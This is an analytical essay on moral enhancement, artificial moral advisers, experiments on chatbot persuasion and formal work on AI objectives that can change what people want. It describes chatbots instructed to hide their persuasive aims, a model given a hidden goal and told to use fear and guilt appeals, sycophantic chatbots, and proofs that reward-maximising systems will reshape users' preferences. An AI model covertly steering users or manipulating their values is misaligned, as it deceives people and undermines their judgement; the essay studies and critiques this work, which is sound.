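- Conceptual understanding means being clear about what ideas such as killing or justice involve and where they apply.
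- Empirical competence is the ability to remember, know and assess relevant facts. Before deciding whether a senator deserves punishment for taking bribes, one has to find out whether he took any.
- Openness to revision is a willingness to change one's mind after finding a serious flaw in one's view.
- Empathetic understanding is the ability to imagine what other people are going through.
- Bias avoidance means keeping irrelevant factors out of a moral judgement.

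Someone could have all six and still judge badly, but Schaefer and Savulescu think improving them would usually help. They suggest teaching them in schools and considering them when choosing jurors or members of ethics committees.

An obvious objection is that good reasoning from bad principles leads to bad conclusions. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape is wrong. If Huck had been more logical and more willing to act on his principles, he might have handed Jim over.

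Schaefer and Savulescu answer that the other capacities would have had the opposite effect on Huck. With a better grasp of the facts, he might have rejected the racist claims used to defend slavery, and with more empathy he would have better understood what slavery meant for Jim. They add that anyone who resolves a contradiction gives up a set of views that could not all have been true. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the new views are better, since Huck could also have become consistent by abandoning his sympathy for Jim. Schaefer and Savulescu see no reason to think that people would systematically correct themselves in the wrong direction, but a slaveholding society seems to provide one, because it teaches everyone the same false principle.

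### Whether better reasoning favours some conclusions

To reduce bias, a shaper has to know which factors are irrelevant. Race is an easy case, but people disagree about whether it is biased to put one's own country first. Schaefer and Savulescu consider counting a factor as a bias only if the person making the judgement thinks it is irrelevant. A shaper could apply this rule without taking sides but would have to leave a sincere racist's racism alone. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that most racism today is unintentional and conflicts with what people say they believe.

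Empathy raises a similar problem. In 2015 Schaefer set aside improving people's emotions because it is hard to say which emotions are working well without first judging the conduct they lead to. A year later, Schaefer and Savulescu tried to avoid this problem by choosing empathy over sympathy. Sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, which is already a moral aim, whereas empathy only means understanding what someone else feels.

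They use torture to illustrate what empathy can contribute. Suppose a legislator is voting on a bill that would let the police torture terrorism suspects. She expects the police would torture 100 people and prevent 20 deaths, and she supports whichever option causes less harm. At first she pictures torture as a very unpleasant afternoon. Then a shaper increases her empathy, and she imagines the suspects' terror and the years of nightmares afterwards. The numbers below are invented.

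| | At first | After imagining the suspects | After also imagining bereaved families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of torturing 100 people | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 | 100 × 30 = 3,000 |
| Harm of 20 deaths | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 20 × 170 = 3,400 |
| Her vote | For | Against | For |

The second column shows indirect enhancement at its best. The only change is that the legislator now understands something she was already trying to take into account. Nobody told her that torture was wrong, and her principle and forecast are the same as before. But the third column shows that her vote also depends on whose suffering she imagines, so the shaper could change her vote by choosing whom to show her.

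A fair shaper would presumably have her imagine everyone the bill affects, but it would then have to decide who counts. On other bills, it might have to decide whether to include animals or people not yet born, and legislators themselves disagree about these moral questions.

A human teacher can rarely predict where better reasoning will lead a pupil. A superintelligence might be able to predict how the legislator would vote after each improvement it could make to her thinking. If it chose an improvement to get a particular vote, it would be enhancing her directly, even if the improvement only helped her imagine other people's pain. It could choose on other grounds, but an observer would find it hard to tell, because the improvement might be the same either way.

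### Machines that advise on moral questions

Philosophers have proposed AI systems, called artificial moral assistants, that would help people with moral decisions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) arranges these assistants by how much of the thinking they leave to the user.

At one extreme, the machine decides what is right and the user does it. Its designers would have to choose a moral theory, and there is no theory that everyone accepts. The user might also act better without getting better at moral judgement. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) makes a similar point about calculators, which give people the right answer to a multiplication without improving their arithmetic.

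A second kind of assistant applies the user's own principles. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes one based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would take account of each user's values. For example, a user who told it she wanted to avoid cruelty to animals could ask which eggs to buy.

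Such an assistant could become an echo chamber. If it had applied the principles Huck professed, it would have told him to hand Jim over. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, presumably including maximising other people's suffering. But the designers would have to decide which principles to exclude, so they could not leave every moral question to the user.

Lara and Deckers proposed a third kind, which would question users as Socrates did. It would ask for their reasons, point out inconsistencies and raise considerations they had missed, then leave the decision to them. This comes closest to indirect enhancement, although a machine that chooses the questions can still influence the answers.

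### How well language models do it

Galatolo and colleagues favour the third kind, and tested whether language models could do the reasoning it requires. Their benchmark, AMAeval, divides this reasoning into two tasks. In the first, the model works out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation. In the second, it judges whether an action and its consequences meet that requirement. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value of sanctity requires the doctor to uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die would violate that requirement.

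The researchers used OpenAI models to write the scenarios and lines of reasoning, and people with at least graduate-level education then judged the reasoning. Each of the 18 models tested rated existing arguments and wrote its own. A separate model, trained on the human judgements, graded the arguments the tested models wrote.

Qwen 2.5-32B had the highest overall score, 62.19 out of 100, just ahead of Gemma 3-12B with 61.94. The lowest score was 24.53. When Qwen wrote its own arguments, it did well on 97% of those that applied a requirement but only 70% of those that derived one. All but one of the models did better at applying requirements than at deriving them.

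These figures are less precise than they look. The model that marked the arguments agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time. The test also left out closed models and models trained to reason at length before answering, so it is weak evidence about the best systems available now.

The researchers' proposed assistant may also be less neutral than it seems. They want it to work with any set of values supplied by "the relevant moral authorities", so users would reason for themselves but from values someone else chose.

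Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* that an assistant should sometimes challenge its user and gradually withdraw its help. They compared styles of advice by instructing each of five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to act as a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor or a virtuous example. Each model then discussed six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. Raters scored the conversations for qualities such as support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotions and willingness to challenge.

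| Style | Average rating (1 to 7) | Evenness across qualities | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| Virtuous example | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |

The Socratic questioner had the highest average rating, but the virtuous example won because the final score is the average rating multiplied by evenness. One of the researchers was the only rater for most of the conversations.

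The researchers supplied the users' lines, so the study can't show whether anyone would have reasoned better after talking to these assistants. A change in someone's moral views would not show better reasoning either, because a machine can change a person's mind without improving her judgement.

### Losing the skill of moral judgement

People who let a machine make their moral decisions may get worse at making them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that the literature consists mostly of conceptual work and narrative reviews, so there is little direct evidence of moral deskilling. This may be partly because it is hard to measure. If a doctor gets worse at reading scans, later tests will reveal her mistakes. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible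 AI* (2025) points out that ethical judgements have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, so it is harder to tell when someone relies on a machine too much.

There is better evidence that some people leave moral judgements to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of these conversations showed a severe tendency by the user to defer to Claude on moral questions, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. The researchers found no conversation in which this had clearly led someone to a judgement against their own values, but people affected in this way might not return to say so.

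In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more favourably than average. Training an assistant to please users might therefore make it more willing to decide for them and less inclined to question them as Socrates would.

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Moral judgement seems to be such a skill.

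*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) distinguishes two worries about doctors depending on machines. The practical worry, that doctors can't do without them, matters less as the machines become more reliable. The deeper worry is that exercising the skills that make up the virtues may be an essential part of a good human life, and even a perfectly reliable machine can't do that for anyone.

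The practical worry may also last longer in ethics than in medicine. Suppose a woman would get 80 out of 100 difficult moral decisions right alone, and an assistant would get 99 right. If she always follows its advice, she makes 19 fewer mistakes, but she may lose the judgement she would need to notice the remaining one. That mistake might also be deliberate. Erler and Müller warn that a company could programme an adviser to steer users towards the company's interests. They suggest certification and detailed explanations for every recommendation, but the explanations would protect only users who can still assess them.

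*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who plan to delegate only a few decisions may always hand over the same kind of task first and lose that skill. There is no sure remedy, because the system people rely on most may also be the one that frees most of their attention for other decisions. Reflecting on which of their abilities are getting weaker might help a little.

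### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis worried about people who could choose the moral views of everyone born after them. He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. An airline passenger, for example, can't fly on his own, and the airline can refuse to carry him. Earlier generations also have power over later ones. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked, the descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how those machines would be used. Since only a few people in that generation would make the decision, a few hundred might rule billions.

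Lewis called these few people the Conditioners. He thought they would differ from the parents and teachers who have always tried to shape children, because those earlier educators had little success and were passing on moral standards that they believed applied to themselves as well. He compared the earlier educators to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The Conditioners would regard morality as something they produced, so they could not appeal to duty when deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. Lewis thought they would have only their own impulses to act on.

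The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in a January 2024 essay, *On the abolition of man*. He agrees that people with such power could do terrible harm by losing sight of an objective morality, if one exists. But he denies that shaping future values has to be tyranny if none exists. By Lewis's reasoning, a father who taught his small daughter to share would be a tyrant too, since she may not yet have any settled values for him to respect.

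Carlsmith also thinks Lewis overlooks the difference between creating a person and altering one. Arranging for Bob, who will love joy and beauty, to be born instead of Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, is not like breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain.

Suppose Bob's creator also knows that Bob will use a powerful machine to spread joy. Carlsmith thinks Bob still chooses freely, because he can deliberate for as long as he likes and does what he thinks best. This is a compatibilist answer, so a libertarian won't accept it. Carlsmith replies that if Bob is unfree because his choice has causes, he would be just as unfree if nobody had planned those causes.

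This is a better reply to Lewis's concern about freedom than to his concern about power. Bob may be free even though a few people have decided what billions like him will want. Carlsmith accepts that this could be tyranny, for instance if a dictator filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

Carlsmith also thinks Lewis is wrong that the Conditioners would have only impulses to guide them. People who love joy can refuse to make their descendants love cruelty, because they don't want a cruel world. They would be judging their values by those same values, but he sees no confusion in that. He seems right that the Conditioners would have reasons to act, though those reasons might not be good.

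Carlsmith thinks the ethics of changing existing people depends on the method and on whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by altering his neurons. He also thinks that forcing values on people could be wrong even if those values were objectively true.

Carlsmith makes an exception for a Nazi who is about to kill five children. He thinks one may shoot the Nazi with a dart that permanently makes him kind, if that is the only way to stop him. This is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from ours. It would be wrong to use the dart on a law-abiding man who only wants to stack paperclips in his garden. By this standard, a shaper may stop the poisoner but may not make everybody good.

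Carlsmith doesn't think we should leave future values alone, since chance and other people would then determine them, and neither is always a better guide. Even a machine that acted on what people would want after further reflection would give the present generation influence over later ones. He thinks humanity should become much wiser before making any irreversible choice of this kind. But a superintelligence that helped people become wiser would have to decide what counts as an improvement, just as the shaper who increased the legislator's empathy did.

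## What conversations with AI already do to moral judgements

A chatbot can guide thousands of people at once through the kind of thought experiment Carlsmith welcomed. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such conversations change people's moral judgements and whether the changes last.

### Arguing from duty or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules and duties, and the other from whatever would do the most good overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one randomly assigned chatbot, judging each again right after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged them all again alone.

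Each dilemma describes a harmful act, and the question is whether it would be appropriate. In ten of them, the act does enough good that someone who looks only at consequences would accept it, while someone with a rule against harming people would reject it. In the other ten, the act does too little good, so both people would reject it.

The researchers used these answers to measure each inclination separately, with a method called process dissociation. They assumed that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. *U* is the share of wasteful harms she rejects minus the share of worthwhile harms she rejects. *D* is the share of worthwhile harms she rejects, divided by 1 − *U*.

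Suppose a woman rejects nine of the ten wasteful harms and six of the ten worthwhile ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If a chatbot persuades her to reject just three of the worthwhile harms, *U* doubles to 0.6, but *D* falls only to 0.75. The table gives average scores, standardised so that 0 is roughly the average for the whole study.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
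|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle without significantly changing the other. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their duty scores and 0.98 in their consequences scores, which are large gaps. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

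People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot rather than internalised the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues infer they did. New dilemmas would have been a better test. The study also had no group that chatted about something neutral. That matters less, because random assignment means that practice or boredom would have affected both groups alike and can't explain the gaps between them.

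A second study tested for effects on questions the chatbots had not discussed. In it, 274 Americans talked through the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or answered them alone, then rated 11 new policies they imagined their local government was considering. People who talked to the duty chatbot had duty scores 0.77 standard deviations higher than those who answered alone. A statistical analysis linked these higher scores to less agreement with 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for all 11. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect on agreement was −0.52 for free choice on abortion, −0.44 for compulsory vaccination and −0.31 for allowing torture in the interrogation of terrorists. The consequences chatbot had no such indirect effect on views of any policy.

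These figures are weaker evidence than the gaps in the first study because they are the part of the effect that a statistical model attributes to people's duty scores, not the raw differences between the groups. The researchers measured the scores and the policy views after the conversations, so something else could have influenced both.

Higher duty scores went with opposition both to legal euthanasia and to restrictions on owning guns, which is also odd if people were applying a principle. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking about duties makes people wary of taking part in any change that might be wrong, and every policy on the list was a change. If so, the duty chatbot made people more cautious about politics without arguing for political caution.

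### Pushing ratings up or down

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 people in Hong Kong, most of them students or recent graduates in their early twenties. Each person read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

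The persuading chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. If the first rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Forty-seven people rated the scenarios again about two weeks later, and the chatbot had tried to raise at least some of the ratings from 26 of them.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to raise the rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
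| Tried to lower the rating | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

A bigger problem is regression to the mean. Someone may rate the teacher's act 8 partly because she is in a bad mood, and might rate it 7 on another day. Unusually high ratings therefore tend to fall when people rate the same act again, and unusually low ones tend to rise. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle, where many would have moved anyway. The steady average for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel each other out.

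The researchers dealt with this by splitting the neutral scenarios into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Right after the conversations, ratings had not changed significantly in either set, while ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about had moved in the intended direction. So the immediate effect seems real, although the evidence for leniency is only just significant (*p* = 0.045).

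The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up two weeks later, high ratings in the neutral scenarios had fallen too, though nobody had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, since the ratings their chatbot had lowered did not change during those two weeks. But those ratings were already closer to the middle, so they had less far to drift. The researchers would need to show that persuaded ratings changed more from first to last than neutral ratings that started at the same level, and they don't report this comparison. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the direction of persuasion at random for each scenario. Lyu and colleagues assigned their chatbots at random, so their two-week result is more convincing.

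People liked the persuading and neutral chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing, with no significant difference on either question. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because a person can know that someone is trying to change her mind and still like him as much as someone who isn't. A more direct test would have been to ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their ratings, and in which direction.

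Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and talking to the chatbot hardly changed these ratings. Afterwards, they thought the acts they had judged most harshly were less immoral, but they didn't want significantly lighter punishments.

### Whether reasons make the difference

In both studies, the chatbots gave reasons for their views. An earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), suggests that people may follow moral advice without any. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing him. When ChatGPT's advice included an argument, 70% of those advised to push thought it was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to.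 Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Removing the argument made no significant difference, whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) fits this suggestion. In the study, 130 younger and older adults in Japan judged a trolley dilemma and then saw ChatGPT's arguments against their judgement. About a third reversed it. People who had been unsure of their first answer were more likely to change it, but people who trusted AI more were not. The study had no comparison group, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway.

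Trolley dilemmas may understate how much reasons matter, because people have no more facts to learn about them, as they often do about real political disputes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to win support for real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, support tended to rise more in those where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87).

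### From judgements to conduct

The studies of trolley dilemmas and immorality ratings don't show that anyone behaved differently afterwards. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour with real money in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. People entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The average pledge was £25.80 among those who first discussed it with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another person, and £30.40 among those who had no advice. The differences were not significant, even though people found ChatGPT much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers.

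Nobody had told ChatGPT to persuade anyone, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did.

AI models can persuade people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people in all, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed a petition with their real name and email address by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI model did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

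But changing someone's mind and getting her to act seem to be different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's views and how many signatures it got. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their views, but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of view were mostly among people who didn't. So Teng's chatbot could have changed what people thought of the teacher without changing what they would do if they saw him pick up the ruler. Signing a petition takes only a minute, so these results also don't show that AI could talk anyone into a major sacrifice.

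### Hidden and declared aims

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

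Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw the label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the instructions, who also reported arguing back more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly links weaker persuasion to a belief that the chatbot is politically biased.

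Warnings don't always help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61% did. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 56% still chose one, which was not significantly lower. A general warning may be easier to ignore than the chatbot's own instructions, or people may mind less about being steered towards a novel than towards a political opinion.

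Unlike Teng's team, Salvi and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any bias. Only 22% noticed it when the chatbot promoted books without a warning, and only 15% when it was instructed to be subtle. This is much better evidence that people can miss an attempt to influence them, though the study was about shopping rather than morality.

Participants in these experiments were formally free in every choice, but the conversations differed in how far they let participants use their judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers reasons that a person can examine, while manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason or weakens it.

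Conversations with Lyu's chatbots had some features of rational persuasion. People could question the arguments and ask how a principle applied to the case, and they gave their verdicts after the discussion. Someone who heard a chatbot argue from duty in 20 dilemmas in a row could also have worked out which moral view it was promoting.

Teng's persuading chatbot is a harder case. It often asked good questions about how much harm an act did, what pressure the wrongdoer was under and whether the damage could be undone. But its instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. A student who had rated the teacher's act 3 would hear mostly about the harm to the pupil, while one who had rated it 8 would hear mostly about the teacher's situation. Either student could check every point and find it sound,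 but couldn't tell that the chatbot had chosen its points to oppose their first rating.

It would therefore be a mistake to look only for crude tricks. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India. In one version they also told it to use techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, such techniques appeared in 30% of its replies in the first version and 9% in the second, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. (In conversations about health, the version with the tricks reversed more people's opinions.)

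Unplanned influence can also be hard to see. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily took their side or did not. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering chatbot came away about one point surer that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Even so, people called it fair and objective as often as they did the other chatbot, and said they were more likely to use it again.

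In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people about a chatbot's aim removed about half of its influence, which gives a rough estimate of how much of that influence depended on hiding the aim. The remaining influence may not reflect good reasoning, since people can know what an advocate wants and still fall for a bad argument. Some of the lost influence may also have been legitimate, because people who learn that a campaign is behind an argument may reject it even when it is sound.

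## What a superintelligence should aim at when it can change what people want

The chatbots in those experiments had narrow aims, such as raising or lowering a moral rating. The designers of a superintelligence would probably give it a much broader aim, and "satisfy human values" is an obvious candidate. A machine that could change only the world around us would have to do this by bringing people what they want, but one that could also change people could make them want whatever it can easily bring.

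### Two evenings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nora has two free evenings and values an evening of X at 5 points and an evening of Y at 1. The machine can leave her alone, and she gets X on both evenings. Or it can spend the first evening changing what she wants. She then gets nothing she values that night, but on the second evening she gets Y, which she now values at 12.

| | First evening | Second evening | Total by her values at each moment | Total by her original values |
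|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | X | X | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Changed | Neither | Y | 0 + 12 = 12 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The change produces a higher total than leaving Nora as she is if each evening counts at the value she places on it at the time, but a much lower one if her original values count throughout. The instruction "Satisfy Nora's values" doesn't specify which total to maximise. Studying her more closely wouldn't help, because the machine already knows exactly what she would value with or without the change.

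Using her original values seems right if X is dinner with friends and Y is a night at the slot machines. But suppose Y is chamber music, which bores her now, and the machine would spend the first evening teaching her to follow it. She would be delighted with the result and grateful for the lesson. A machine that used her original values would still refuse to teach her, because the numbers are the same as before.

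Those values might include a wish to change. If Nora has always wanted to love chamber music, and coming to love it is worth 10 points to her, the lesson scores 11 by her original values and is better than leaving her alone. But this standard allows only growth that people already want, and they are often glad to have learned things they never asked to learn.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). AI researchers usually represent what a person wants by one fixed reward function, which assigns a number to each thing a machine might do. Carroll and colleagues instead give a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state" she could be in, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change both the world and her cognitive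 state. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The first exposure scores -100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. If the AI scores each moment by the values Bob has then, its total returns to zero on the second exposure and is positive from the third onwards. If it uses only his original values, it doesn't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his values, it would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he began to doubt.

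Serving someone's original values can mean changing him for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one while he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer could choose. The table applies each to Nora, assuming that her values would not have changed without the machine and that she would still value X at 5 after the change.

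| Objective | Values that count | Change Nora? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Yes | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with, applied to the whole period | Yes | What she wanted beforehand counts for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | No | Old values become permanent, or she ends up like the poet |
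| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the machine | No | The machine can't aim to improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the machine doesn't affect how they develop | No | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | No | The machine can't plan, and may still do harm |
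| Privileged reward | A set that the designers think correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | No | Often only inaction is acceptable |

ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, lets an AI influence a person only if every version of her that could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. Among the options that pass, the AI picks one where no alternative would be better for one version of her without being worse for another. This protects Nora from the slot machines, but it also rules out the music lesson, which would leave her 9 points worse off by her original values.

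The choice also depends on how far ahead the machine plans. If it considers only the first evening, it will give Nora X, because changing her earns nothing that night. Over ten evenings, changing her earns 9 × 12 = 108 points by her values at each moment, compared with 50 for leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the change allows a higher long-run average reward than is achievable without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause it.

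Systems that optimize only for the next step have a different fault, in that they ignore later effects. A misleading headline, for example, gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored recommendation systems with longer horizons.

They think existing methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks come close to optimising real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles optimising final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

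The mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, as Nora's two versions of Y show. Several of the objectives also depend on what a person would have wanted if the machine had done nothing. That is hard to estimate even for a video site, and it might mean very little once a superintelligence had run the economy for twenty years. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

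### Which changes are legitimate

One way to judge a change in what people want is by how it comes about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should follow the standards of a social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than simply maximise anyone's preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A music teacher, for example, may change her pupils' tastes, but not by drugging them. This model is sensible for a chatbot but gives less guidance about a superintelligence, because nobody has experience of a role that includes the power to redesign people.

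In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that such influence isn't bad in itself. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives some support for the first claim. It reports that people's priorities shifted towards personal concerns while they talked with an AI that named no values and wasn't trying to persuade them, though the shift had receded by the next task.

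Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would probably often recommend doing nothing, which always passes its test. They would have an AI promote a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits.

- Inner coherence: the AI should not set her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she should not reject what happened.
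- Bounded influence: the AI should not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not add to the factual errors that affect what she wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would offer little protection, because a machine that made Nora love slot machines would also have made her glad of the change. The other limits make this harder. The machine couldn't mislead her about the odds to win her approval, and raising her rating of Y from 1 to 12 in one evening would break any reasonable limit on speed.

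But a limit on speed would also rule out some good changes. The neo-Nazi who was sickened by his fellow protesters changed a great deal in one day. And honest, gradual change could make Nora either more religious or less religious without breaking any of the five limits. Kanwal and Tran admit that their limits aren't the only defensible ones, and that someone still has to say which changes count as improvements. They also accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for an addict, who may need help to regain control of her life.

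Sharma and colleagues needed a practical version of this distinction to look for distorted value judgements in conversations with Claude. They did not count a change in values as distortion if it followed naturally from correcting a factual mistake, or if the user had thought the AI's view over and felt that it represented her own values. These rules are reasonable for current chatbots, but a superintelligence could presumably produce that feeling too.

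### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would extrapolate how people's wishes would develop and look for wishes that cohered, or agreed with one another. He meant this as a starting point, not a permanent rule.

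This works well in simple cases. Suppose Nora reaches for a bottle of bleach, thinking it is water. The machine can tell that she wouldn't want it if she knew more. The proposal also allows for moral growth, which a machine tied to her present wishes would prevent. Carroll and colleagues class the proposal as a privileged reward because it treats one set of values as the correct one.

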